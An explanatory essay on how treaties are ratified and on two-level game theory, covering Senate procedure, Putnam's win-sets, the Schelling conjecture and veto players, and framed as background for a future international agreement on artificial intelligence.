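# Two-level games and domestic ratification: how politics at home blocks arms and environmental treaties, and what that implies for an AI agreement

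## How a signed treaty becomes binding, and who can stop it

After a president or prime minister negotiates a treaty, a legislature, or part of one, usually has to approve it before it binds the country. Negotiators who expect opposition at home push for different terms, and foreign governments are wary of promises that a hostile legislature may refuse to honour. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this bargaining at home and abroad a two-level game. It has shaped agreements on nuclear weapons and climate and wrecked several of them, and a binding international agreement on artificial intelligence would have to go through the same procedures.

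Lawyers sort international deals by their legal force. In international law, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the United States joins without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. One example is the April 2025 agreement with Ukraine on a reconstruction investment fund, which appears in *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A political commitment is an international undertaking with no legal force. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, the law professor Duncan Hollis (2026) calls the Obama-era nuclear deal with Iran probably the most prominent example. Americans use the word "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate, so they don't call an executive agreement a treaty,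 although it is one in international law.

### From signature to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British edition, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the whole sequence for making a treaty. It took effect on 27 January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, and the text has been before the Senate since 1971. American officials still treat much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through settled practice.

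Negotiators begin by adopting a text. All the states that drafted it must agree, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. Their representatives then fix the wording, often by signing it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do this because of their office, while most other representatives need a document called "full powers" that authorizes them.

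The legal effect of a signature depends on the treaty. Governments can agree that signing alone will bind them, but the large arms and environmental treaties require a separate, later act. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that a signatory refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. A government that has signed a promise to scrap its missiles need not start scrapping them, but it would struggle to justify rushing to build more. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party, as the United States did by letter in 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court.

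The next step is domestic approval, and international law leaves the procedure to each state's constitution. Once the treaty is approved, the government can ratify it. In law, ratification is the international act by which a state formally consents to a treaty's obligations. The government ratifies by exchanging a document with its treaty partner or depositing it with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Putnam and the political scientists who followed him use "ratification" more loosely, for any domestic approval that an agreement needs. A treaty can therefore be ratified in their sense but not in law, if parliament has approved it but the government has not yet exchanged or deposited the document.

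Even after a state deposits its ratification, the treaty may not yet be in force. Most treaties set their own conditions for entry into force, such as a number of ratifications, and if a treaty sets none, every negotiating state has to consent. A state that ratifies early can wait years for the treaty to take effect. A state that joins after the treaty takes effect is normally bound from the date it consents.

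Once a treaty is in force, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to carry it out. The Vienna Convention makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. Opponents at home therefore have their best chance of stopping a treaty before the government deposits its instrument of ratification. If a legislature waits until afterwards to refuse the necessary money or laws, it puts its own country in breach.

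### The American procedure

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two-thirds of the Senators present concur". The president ratifies treaties, although news reports often say the Senate does. The Senate votes on a resolution giving its advice and consent, which senators call the "resolution of ratification". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), this resolution empowers the president to ratify the treaty. The president may still decline, as Arthur Rynearson notes in an account of the procedure on the U.S. Senate's website. After the Senate amended and approved William Howard Taft's arbitration treaties with Britain and France in 1912, he dropped both because he disliked the changes.

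The process starts when the president sends the text to the Senate. There is no deadline, so a president who expects defeat can withhold the treaty indefinitely. The Senate refers treaties it receives to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report them back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action at all.

Doing nothing is an effective way to block a treaty because the Senate has no deadline to act. Bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, but treaties stay before the Senate until it disposes of them or sends them back. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate does not finish with it before the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. The Senate occasionally returns old treaties to the executive branch in bulk. GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter in the Senate's manual of precedents, describes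 mass returns in 1937, 1947 and 1952, with some of the treaties dating back to 1910.

A treaty that the committee reports goes onto the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor, and must wait there for a day. The majority leader, who controls the schedule, then decides whether and when to call it up, using a motion that opponents cannot debate. Opponents can still prolong debate on the treaty itself unless 60 senators vote to end it, and even then it can run for up to 30 more hours.

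Leaders would rather avoid all this and proceed by unanimous consent, which gives any one senator some leverage. A senator places a "hold" by warning the leadership of an objection. Senate rules provide for publishing holds, including those on treaties. *Executive Calendar* (Creviston, 2026), the Senate's list for 23 June, shows two, both placed by Senator Ron Wyden on military promotions. A hold cannot block a treaty if the majority leader is willing to spend several days on it, but few treaties are worth that much time to a leader. Senator Rand Paul's objections to sharing taxpayers' financial data held up a group of tax treaties for years. The Senate received one of them, with Chile, in 2012 and approved it only in June 2023.

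Senators can also change what they are approving. They may amend the text, which sends the president back to the foreign governments, but more often they attach conditions to the resolution. A reservation alters the legal effect of a provision for the United States. An understanding or declaration records how the United States reads the treaty or means to apply it. The Congressional Research Service notes that these additions need only a simple majority. Fifty-one senators can therefore add terms that foreign partners may reject, even when far more than 51 would have voted for the treaty without them. International law limits reservations in some cases. Some treaties prohibit them altogether, and when a small group of states has agreed to a treaty on the essential condition that all of them apply it in full, a reservation requires acceptance by every one of them.

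Then comes the vote. The threshold is two thirds of the senators present and voting, so with all 100 in the chamber a treaty needs 67 and 34 opponents can defeat it. On 4 December 2012 the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities got 61 votes to 38, as *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress* records. With 99 senators voting it needed 66. A margin of 23 votes, comfortable for nearly any other purpose, left it five short. (The nuclear test ban, in 1999, did not even reach a majority.)

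The House of Representatives has no say in approving treaties, but many treaties require money or changes to American law, and ProQuest's *Treaties*, a research guide, identifies this as the point where the House becomes involved. Implementing legislation is an ordinary bill that both chambers must pass. A ratified treaty binds the country even if Congress has not passed the bill, so presidents have good reason to wait for the law before depositing the ratification. The United States followed this order with the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books for blind readers. The Senate consented in June 2018, Congress amended the copyright statute that October, and the United States became a party in 2019.

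### Treaties that never get a vote

Floor defeats like the one in 2012 are unusual. The Heritage Foundation's *Clearing Out the Bulging Treaty In-Box*, an older paper from a conservative think tank, describes two other ways for a treaty to fail. Some treaties are never sent to the Senate, historically because the administration expected to lose. Others remain there without a vote, either because they lack the votes to pass or because their supporters don't want to see them defeated. Supporters may prefer to wait for a friendlier Senate because a recorded defeat would let foreign governments see how far short the president fell. President Jimmy Carter signed the convention on discrimination against women and submitted it in 1980. The committee has since approved it, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

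An older case is a labour convention on the right to organise. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* page dates the last action to 27 August 1949.

It is hard to give an exact count of the treaties now waiting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* list has roughly 150 entries, but it mixes approved treaties with pending ones. Legis1, a political information service, put the backlog at "dozens" in 2026. That order of magnitude is plausible, but the same article wrongly places those treaties on the Executive Calendar. The calendar's treaty section was blank on 23 June 2026 and again in the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (2026) for 24 August. A treaty normally has to be on that calendar before the full Senate can take it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Executive Calendar* (2025), so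 on those dates no treaties were ready for a vote and the whole backlog was in committee.

Little suggests that the committee will act on it soon. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Readout* (2026) shows that the committee approved seven nominees and three lists of Foreign Service officers at its meeting on 1 December 2026 but took up no treaties. It is also receiving few new ones. By August 2026 its list for the Congress that began in January 2025 held one treaty, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases, and the last recorded action on that agreement came six days before Donald Trump returned to office.

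The decline in treaty approvals started earlier. Just Security found that presidents' use of the Senate route fell under Barack Obama to its lowest level since the Second World War, and the Senate was doing little with the treaties it did receive. *President Obama Calls out the Senate on Treaties* (2016), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, complained that the Senate was refusing to act even on tax treaties, which earlier administrations had found entirely uncontroversial. At that point, the Senate had approved only four treaties since 2012, all of them about fish.

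The United States still makes binding agreements. The State Department reported 311 agreements and significant nonbinding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis notes that 88 were nonbinding, which leaves 223 with legal force. Over the same eighteen months, the Senate received three treaty documents. Congress has worried for half a century about presidents bypassing the Senate, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) traces the reporting law to that concern in the early 1970s.

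### How other powers approve treaties

No other major power requires anything quite like a two-thirds vote in one chamber. Under China's constitution, the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. The Communist Party leadership controls its membership and agenda, so it is hard to imagine the committee publicly rejecting a treaty the leadership wants. The real decision is made earlier and in private, which makes it harder for foreign negotiators to read.

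Russia ratifies a treaty by passing a federal law. The bill needs the votes of a majority of all 450 deputies in the State Duma, the lower house, then goes to the Federation Council and finally to the president for signature. Either chamber can formally block a treaty, but in practice both follow the Kremlin.

British ministers can ratify a treaty without winning a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can repeat its objection indefinitely, while the House of Lords can only force an explanation. Parliament has more power over domestic law, because a treaty changes nothing in British courts until an Act gives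 it effect.

The European Union has the most complicated procedure. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises talks, which the Commission usually conducts. The Council later concludes the agreement, normally by a weighted majority but unanimously in some fields. The European Parliament must consent to many kinds of agreement, including those in areas where it shares lawmaking power with the Council. When a treaty also covers matters that belong to the member states, each of them usually has to ratify it too, under its own constitution, which adds many possible vetoes. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, withheld its approval for the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Belgium could not sign without that approval, and the EU waited about two weeks while Wallonia bargained.

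## Two-level games: bargaining abroad while seeking approval at home

A parliament that can refuse a treaty, as Wallonia's could, affects the terms long before anyone votes. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) tried to explain how. He began with a summit where foreign demands also affected domestic politics, because leaders used them to win arguments they were losing at home.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

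In the mid-1970s the Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. The Carter administration, backed by the weaker economies and many economists, wanted the United States, Germany and Japan to stimulate demand together and so raise growth everywhere else. The Germans and Japanese objected that careful governments should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Schmidt's government in Bonn also complained about America's appetite for imported oil and its apparent indifference to the falling dollar. Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

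The leaders met in Bonn in 1978 and agreed on a package. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of Germany's gross national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. Carter promised to lift the controls that held American oil prices below world levels by the end of 1980. Putnam found that the governments carried out virtually all of the package, although the schedule Carter chose in April 1979 delayed the move to world prices until October 1981, after the next presidential election.

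In Putnam's view, none of the three governments would have gone so far without foreign pressure, but that pressure would not have been enough by itself. Each government contained people who already favoured the foreign demands but were losing the argument at home.

In Germany, officials in Schmidt's office and the economics ministry wanted more stimulus, partly with the 1980 elections in mind, and the Social Democrats and the unions agreed. But they had little hope of overcoming opposition from the finance ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition and the banks, above all the leadership of the Bundesbank, the central bank. Schmidt privately sided with those who wanted stimulus but pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed.

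Similarly, business groups, the trade ministry and some ruling-party politicians in Tokyo used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance ministry insider blamed "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". A trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Carter's economic officials wanted to free oil prices, but his closest political aides opposed it even after the Bonn summit, and opponents in Congress had been blocking it since Richard Nixon's presidency. Both supporters and opponents later agreed that Carter's promise at Bonn played an important part in his final decision to free prices.

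Putnam concedes that this part of his claim is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 1978 without the summit. Economists have since disagreed about whether the package was good policy. Still, the testimony comes from officials on both sides of the internal fights, and what they described is hard to explain if one treats each country as a single actor with a single interest.

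### Two tables

Putnam pictures each leader at two tables. Foreign leaders sit across the first. Legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit around the second, behind the leader. He calls the bargaining between governments, which ends in a tentative agreement, Level I, and the domestic decision on whether to accept it Level II. A leader can describe a deal somewhat differently at each table, but not for long, because people at both will eventually see what it does, such as whether oil prices rise. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

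Ratification in Putnam's wide sense does not require a vote. For example, ratification fails if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but the unions refuse to cooperate. Ratification also does not require a democracy. In 1930, for instance, the Japanese military had a special say in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

The two levels overlap in practice. Leaders sound out opinion at home before they negotiate abroad, and the expectation of rejection at home can end talks before they produce an agreement. Putnam's example is the secret arms-for-hostages deal between the American and Iranian governments, which both seem to have wanted but which collapsed as soon as it became public.

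### The win-set

A country's win-set is the set of possible Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. This definition rests on two rules. First, every party must approve the same text, so an amendment by one legislature counts as a rejection unless every other party accepts it. Putnam admits that the reservations legislatures attach to treaties are a slight exception. Second, each voter compares the text only with no agreement, not with a better text the negotiators might have brought home. Congresswoman Lynn Martin had worries about the 1986 tax reform bill, but she explained that she voted for it because the alternative was the death of tax reform, not a perfect bill.

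An agreement is in the win-set if the share of voters who prefer it to no agreement meets the required majority. Suppose a country decides by simple majority and two agreements, A and B, are possible. 45 percent of voters like A but would rather have no agreement than B, and another 45 percent like B but would rather have no agreement than A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take either over nothing. Each agreement gets 55 percent against no agreement, so the leader can get either one ratified, though both would fail under a two-thirds rule. Now suppose that 90 percent like A but would rather have nothing than B, while the same 10 percent would take either. Only A can pass, so foreign governments that need B will find the divided country easier to deal with than the nearly united one.

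A deal requires the win-sets to overlap and neither chief negotiator to object. Suppose countries X and Y are negotiating over a single figure between 0 and 100. X wants it low and can ratify anything up to 60, while Y wants it high and can ratify anything from 40 up. Both countries could ratify any figure from 40 to 60, and if the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 50.

Y's legislature then raises its minimum to 55. The two countries can now ratify only values from 55 to 60, and the midpoint moves to 57.5. Y's win-set has shrunk, but Y is better off because the deals that dropped out were the ones it liked least. Y gains even if its negotiator argues no better than before, because X's negotiator can no longer propose a lower value that Y's legislature would ratify.

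If Y's minimum rises again, to 65, no deal is possible because X cannot go above 60. The win-sets no longer overlap, although both countries would once have approved 50. Putnam's diagram shows the same progression, in which Y gains from a stricter approval rule, tightens it again and ends in deadlock. He thinks this is roughly what happened between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands war. One capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap, war became almost inevitable.

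A leader can block a deal just as a legislature can. If Y needs at least 55 and X's leader personally refuses to go above 50, there is no deal, even though X's voters would have accepted 60.

### Promises that leaders cannot keep

Small win-sets make agreements less reliable as well as rarer. Much of the theory of international cooperation concerns governments that could keep a promise but break it because they gain from cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. In involuntary defection, a leader means to keep the promise but cannot because domestic approval fails.

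One of his examples comes from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports, but Congress would not approve the change. In the mid-1980s the German government hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because it doubted that Ronald Reagan could win domestic approval for a deficit cut, whatever his intentions.

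Governments can discourage cheating with monitoring, penalties and the prospect of future dealings, but none of these helps much if the foreign president is honest and short of votes. At Bonn the negotiators worried a good deal about whether Carter could deliver on oil and very little about whether he would cheat. The agreement had no staging or conditions to protect one side from another's bad faith, and Germany and Japan had irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his.

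Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart. A leader who no longer wants a deal would prefer to blame the legislature, and can lobby for the deal so weakly that the legislature rejects it.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam groups the causes under domestic preferences and coalitions, domestic institutions, and the negotiators' own strategies.

People's preferences about a deal depend first on what they would lose without one. The more they would lose, the more deals they will accept. Putnam therefore expects small, trade-dependent countries to have large win-sets. Most Americans can do without most agreements because their economy is large and fairly self-sufficient, so the United States can be expected to sign fewer of them and bargain harder over those it does sign.

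The effect of domestic disagreement on a negotiation also depends on what people disagree about. On some issues they want the same thing and differ only over how much to risk for it. Putnam puts the SALT negotiations over Soviet and American nuclear weapons in this group, since no senator was going to complain that a treaty cut the Soviet arsenal too deeply. On these issues hawks oppose doves, the hawks make rejection more likely, and the leader has few allies on the other side of the negotiation. On other issues domestic groups want opposite things. A plan to stimulate the economy may go too far for bankers and not far enough for unions, so a foreign government pressing for stimulus will have the unions' support. This happened in Bonn, and it is why Putnam does not accept that domestic politics always hinders cooperation.

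The size of the win-set also depends on who takes part in the fight over approval. Those with the most at stake, such as an industry facing new competition, get involved when most people stay out. Publicity can draw in others who are less worried about the consequences of failure, which tends to shrink the win-set. Professional diplomats like secrecy partly for this reason.

Institutions determine how large a majority a deal needs and whose consent counts. A two-thirds rule almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, because the leader can rely on votes for a wider range of deals. So does a custom of leaving decisions to officials insulated from politics, such as central bankers. Where approval has several layers, the same constraints apply at each one. When the European Community negotiated over farm trade in the 1980s, every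 member government had to agree, and each had to satisfy its own farmers and, often, its coalition partners.

A leader who faces few domestic constraints can have a weaker bargaining position abroad. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic opinion rules out a bad deal, because their counterparts know that the government can accept whatever it likes.

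Every negotiator wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible but has mixed feelings about his own, because a large one makes agreement easier and also invites the other side to ask for more. Leaders who denounce a foreign rival to look tough in the talks may later find that their own public believed them and won't accept a compromise.

A negotiator who wants to enlarge the win-set can use side payments, which are benefits offered in return for support. Their value depends on who receives them. A small trade concession from a foreign government that wins over two undecided legislators is worth more than a large one that pleases legislators who already favour the treaty. Putnam suggested such targeting as a test of his theory, because a government that thought only of national totals would have no reason to aim its concessions so narrowly. Each negotiator needs the other to win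 the vote at home, so they often cooperate on side payments and have an interest in each other's popularity.

### Linkage, bluffing and foreign pressure

The deals so far have concerned one issue, but most real ones concern several, and adding issues can create majorities that did not exist before. Suppose most Americans oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in exchange for jobs in export industries. Congress cannot make that trade alone, because the jobs depend on faster growth in Germany and Japan. A president can negotiate that growth abroad and bring home a deal that includes both. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It gives voters a new option without changing their preferences.

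Packages can also fail because the group that cares most about an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. During the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each agency writes the national position on its own subject, no foreign legislature would pass the resulting package. The chief negotiator has to trade one agency's wishes against another's.

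Negotiators also have to guess where the other side's limits lie, and they guess badly. Most American officials at Bonn did not understand the game Schmidt was playing with his own colleagues. Negotiators can exploit this uncertainty by bluffing. In the example above, Y's negotiator would like X to believe that the minimum is 58 when it is really 55. But exaggerating the trouble at home can backfire. If X starts to doubt that Y can ratify anything, X will want more in return for taking the risk, and may pretend to have doubts in order to get it. Negotiators do best if they persuade the other side that the deal on the table is certain to pass and that anything slightly worse for their own side is certain to fail. Putnam calls such a win-set "kinky". Carter achieved this on oil by sending Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and then explaining his own political problems to Schmidt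 at length, until Schmidt accepted that immediate decontrol was impossible but decontrol by 1981 was not.

Foreign pressure can also change minds at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. A German supporter of the stimulus welcomed the demands from abroad as a "tailwind", and a reluctant colleague was persuaded when even the cautious central bankers of the Bank for International Settlements endorsed the idea. Sometimes foreign negotiators appeal directly to groups inside the other country. In 1977 the IMF's negotiator in Italy met the unions and left-wing parties that opposed austerity and reworked his proposal to emphasize investment and recovery, without giving up his short-term demands. The Communists supported it at first but later disagreed among themselves over it.

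Foreign pressure can backfire. Putnam expects a backlash mainly when the public sees the source as an adversary, and he thinks persuasion works better on economic questions than on military ones. He also thinks backlash is the less common outcome, because governments avoid applying pressure when they expect it to backfire. He may be right, but then the cases we observe are those in which someone expected pressure to work.

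These effects make the theory hard to model neatly. When the talks change what people at home want, or what they can have, a modeler can't first work out each country's preferences and then use them as fixed inputs to a model of the talks.

### The leader's own aims

Putnam first treats the chief negotiator as an honest broker who wants only what the constituents want, then drops that assumption. Leaders may hope an agreement will make them popular. They may want foreign backing for a policy they could not get through at home, as Schmidt did. Or they may have their own idea of the national interest and be willing to lose votes for it. Putnam thinks this last motive best explains Carter's efforts for the Panama Canal treaties.

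Leaders can refuse to sign, so their own aims narrow the range of possible deals, sometimes greatly. They also have to consider their existing supporters. A trade agreement that helps California's technology firms and hurts Pennsylvania's steelworkers suits a president whose voters are in California. A president who depends on the steelworkers may reject it even if it would pass, because passing it would require a different coalition from the one that elected him.

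Occasionally the public wants a deal more than the leader does. In early 1987 European voters were more willing than their governments to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal to remove two classes of missile from Europe. The leader can usually still veto the deal. But if he would lose his job by refusing, and the other side knows this, the other side gains leverage.

### Do tied hands win better terms?

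The claim that Y gains when its legislature takes a harder line predates Putnam. Political scientists call it the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" (Schelling 1980).

His illustration is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that he would go higher, and would not believe him if he said $16,000 was his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw the same advantage in a government whose negotiators work within limits set by law, when everyone knows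 that Congress will not meet in time to change them.

He attached conditions that people who repeat the idea often leave out. The other side has to see the commitment and believe it. It may also commit itself, and then neither side can move. The other side can sometimes undo the commitment, as when the seller in the house example pays the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Foreign embassies do something similar when they lobby Congress.

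During the Panama talks, American negotiators warned more than once that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Theorists have studied for decades whether such warnings improve the terms, but the answer is less clear.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's account into a formal model and distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, leaders know their own legislatures but foreigners may not. Domestic constraints may or may not strengthen a negotiator in this case, but they do not make ratification difficult. In the second, leaders also have incomplete information about their own domestic politics, so agreements can fail. Iida found that constrained negotiators may still do better on average than unconstrained ones, getting better terms when a deal goes through but sometimes losing the deal.

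How hostile the legislature is also matters. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modelled an executive who bargains over trade and must then satisfy a legislature that wants more protection. Without an election, Schelling's claim holds only if the legislature is not too hawkish, much as a minimum of 55 helps Y and a minimum of 65 does not. They then added an election, so that the executive can only guess what the legislature will want when it votes. In that version, a wider split between executive and legislature makes failure more likely and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign government.

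These models usually assume that only one side is constrained at home. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models domestic constraints on both leaders. If one leader faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained leader gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen.

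In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys points out that a small win-set can exclude good deals as well as bad ones. The paper's more basic objection is that Putnam's voters are short-sighted. They approve anything that beats no agreement and never hold out for more, as Putnam says in a footnote. But if the agreement is set at 50 and X could have ratified 60, a shrewd legislator in Y might vote no and wait for a second round.

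Humphreys built a model in which the legislature can do this. Two leaders take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, each rejection delays a deal by one round, and the legislature has a small stake in whatever its own leader wins. If each leader values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today and there is no legislature, the foreign leader opens by offering about 47 cents. If there is a more patient legislature, which values next round's dollar at 99 cents, the opening offer rises to about 91 cents. The foreign leader is in effect bargaining with the legislature, whose patience strengthens its position.

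In this model everyone prefers any deal to lasting failure, so the win-set excludes no deal and Putnam's mechanism does not operate. The advantage also depends on a refusal leading to new talks. If a refusal ends the talks for good, a legislature that prefers every deal to none has no reason to refuse, and requiring its consent makes no difference. In another of Humphreys's examples, the legislature leaves both leaders worse off. One leader placates it with a concession on an issue that matters little to him and a lot to the other leader, and their payoffs drop from 10 and 9 to 9.7 and 8.3.

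Elections can affect international negotiations in some of the same ways as a ratification vote. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawkish leaders have better leverage to renegotiate after an election because their threats to walk away are believable. When voters choose with the future in mind, that advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse deals than doves would. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, another formal model, treats an agreement signed before an election as the starting point for bargaining after it. The prospect of a new government can help the first negotiation or make it fail, depending on what the parties and the voters want.

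Trade negotiations between the European Union and the United States give the conjecture some support. Meunier and co-authors credited the EU's frequent successes in these negotiations to its institutions, which leave its negotiators little room to make concessions. But the EU also has a very large market, so it is hard to tell how much of its bargaining strength comes from its institutions.

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces how Schelling's idea of tying one's own hands became an answer to an American problem of the 1950s, how to make threats of war believable. Reiter concludes that states do not tie their hands to make commitments to go to war more credible. This finding concerns threats rather than treaties, and a president who needs 67 senators to approve a treaty did not choose that constraint. Still, it is a reason to be careful with accounts in which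 governments bind themselves on purpose.

Overall, this research suggests that a moderately demanding legislature can improve the terms a leader gets if both sides know its limits, but a very hostile or unpredictable one is more likely to prevent an agreement. This is a narrower claim than the one usually credited to Schelling.

### Why leaders bring home deals that fail

Evans, Jacobson and Putnam's *Double-Edged Diplomacy* collects eleven studies that apply the theory to subjects from nuclear disarmament to human rights and trade. In the closing chapter, Evans reported that leaders were often wrong about what they could ratify at home. The editors had expected them to know their own politics much better than foreign politics, but Evans found no evidence that leaders judged their own side substantially better than the other.

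The Turkish and American governments made a serious mistake of this kind in 2003. Turkey's government agreed to let 62,000 American troops cross its territory to open a northern front against Iraq, but parliament refused on 1 March. Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, describes how unprepared both governments were for the refusal. Turkish ports were ready, and ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting off the coast. Three weeks earlier, the same parliament had voted to let American advance teams in to modernise ports and airports, and both governments had taken that vote as a sign that the main one would pass.

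Kibris offers a reason why asking parliament what it would accept may not help a prime minister. In her model, a leader needs the votes of a group in parliament but does not know how much it will accept. The group can send any message without penalty, and everyone hears it, including the foreign government. Members who would accept a modest deal have an incentive to sound tougher, because that may bring them a better one. The leader knows this and discounts whatever they say. Under the model's assumptions, the messages convey no information, and the leader negotiates on his original guess.

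This stark result depends on legislators being able to say anything without consequence. But they can sometimes show what they want by giving something up, and leaders can look at past votes. Kibris also found that when the legislature is more hawkish than the leader, a leader who dislikes risk leaves a wider margin, which lowers the chance of failure. These legislators prefer a cautious leader, although cautious people get worse deals in ordinary bargaining.

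A negotiator may judge the win-set correctly at signing, but domestic approval can still disappear before the government has to carry out its promise. Roesch's *The Six-Party Talks* applies the theory to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear programme between 1994 and 2008, when several agreements broke down after they were signed. Roesch attributes much of this to changes in what each government's domestic constituents would accept, and sometimes to changes in who those constituents were.

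Putnam notes in a footnote that his argument about involuntary defection assumes negotiators are uncertain about the win-sets. If they knew them exactly, they would never submit an agreement that was going to lose. Elsewhere he allows one exception, a negotiator who submits a trial agreement to prove that it cannot pass. A hostile legislature therefore explains why a treaty lacked the votes, but not why a president who could have waited, renegotiated or never signed let the vote go ahead.

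## Veto players, two-thirds majorities and entry-into-force rules

To estimate a win-set, a negotiator has to know whose refusal would block the agreement. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called these people and bodies veto players. Each of them must agree before a policy can change, and in his definition a body agrees by majority vote. He wanted a single way to compare political systems that textbooks treat separately, such as presidential and parliamentary ones.

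### Who counts as a veto player

Some veto players get their power from the constitution. For an American treaty these are the president and the Senate, plus the House of Representatives if the treaty needs implementing legislation. Others get it from party politics. A small party in a coalition government usually has no constitutional power to stop anything, but it can walk out and bring the government down, so Tsebelis counts it as a veto player too. He concedes that a coalition can sometimes pass a law without one of its partners, and that a law all the partners support can still fail if their own members rebel.

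A chamber that can only delay a decision is not a veto player. Tsebelis leaves out the upper houses of Britain and Austria because the lower house can eventually overrule them. By the same test, the House of Commons has a veto over treaties and the House of Lords does not.

Interest groups fall outside the definition as well. An oil company may spend heavily against a climate treaty, but it cannot stop the treaty if enough senators vote for it. Its influence depends on changing the mind of someone who has a veto. Putnam takes a broader view and would count a trade union whose refusal to cooperate ruins an IMF programme. Tsebelis's veto players are easier to count, because most of them can be identified from a constitution and a list of coalition parties. But his count concerns the decision to adopt a policy, and a government can win that decision and still find that nobody at home will carry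 it out.

### Why another veto player never enlarges the win-set

Suppose that several players must all agree before a country promises to cut its emissions, and that without agreement there is no cut. Each has a favourite figure and dislikes going over it as much as falling short by the same amount. The president would like a 10 percent cut, and so prefers any cut between 0 and 20 percent to none. The Senate, treated here as one player, would like 6 percent and so accepts anything up to 12. They can therefore agree on any cut up to 12 percent.

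If the House also has a veto and prefers 15, it accepts anything up to 30, and the limit stays at 12. If it would rather let emissions grow, no cut is acceptable to all three players. Any proposal that satisfies all three must also satisfy any two of them, so the third can remove options but never add one. Tsebelis proves that this holds for any number of issues.

Greater distance between the players has a similar effect, but it depends on the direction in which they move apart. If the Senate's preferred figure drops from 6 to 3, it moves further from the president's 10, and the limit drops from 12 to 6. But if the Senate wanted 18, it would be further still from the president, and the limit would rise to 20, because the president would then be the more reluctant player. The Senate's distance from the president therefore matters less than its closeness to the status quo. This is why Tsebelis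 states the rule for players who move apart "along the same line", which here means that the Senate keeps moving in the same direction.

The example also shows why electing a new president may not change the limit. If the Senate stays at 3, the limit will still be 6 when a president who wants 14 replaces one who wants 10.

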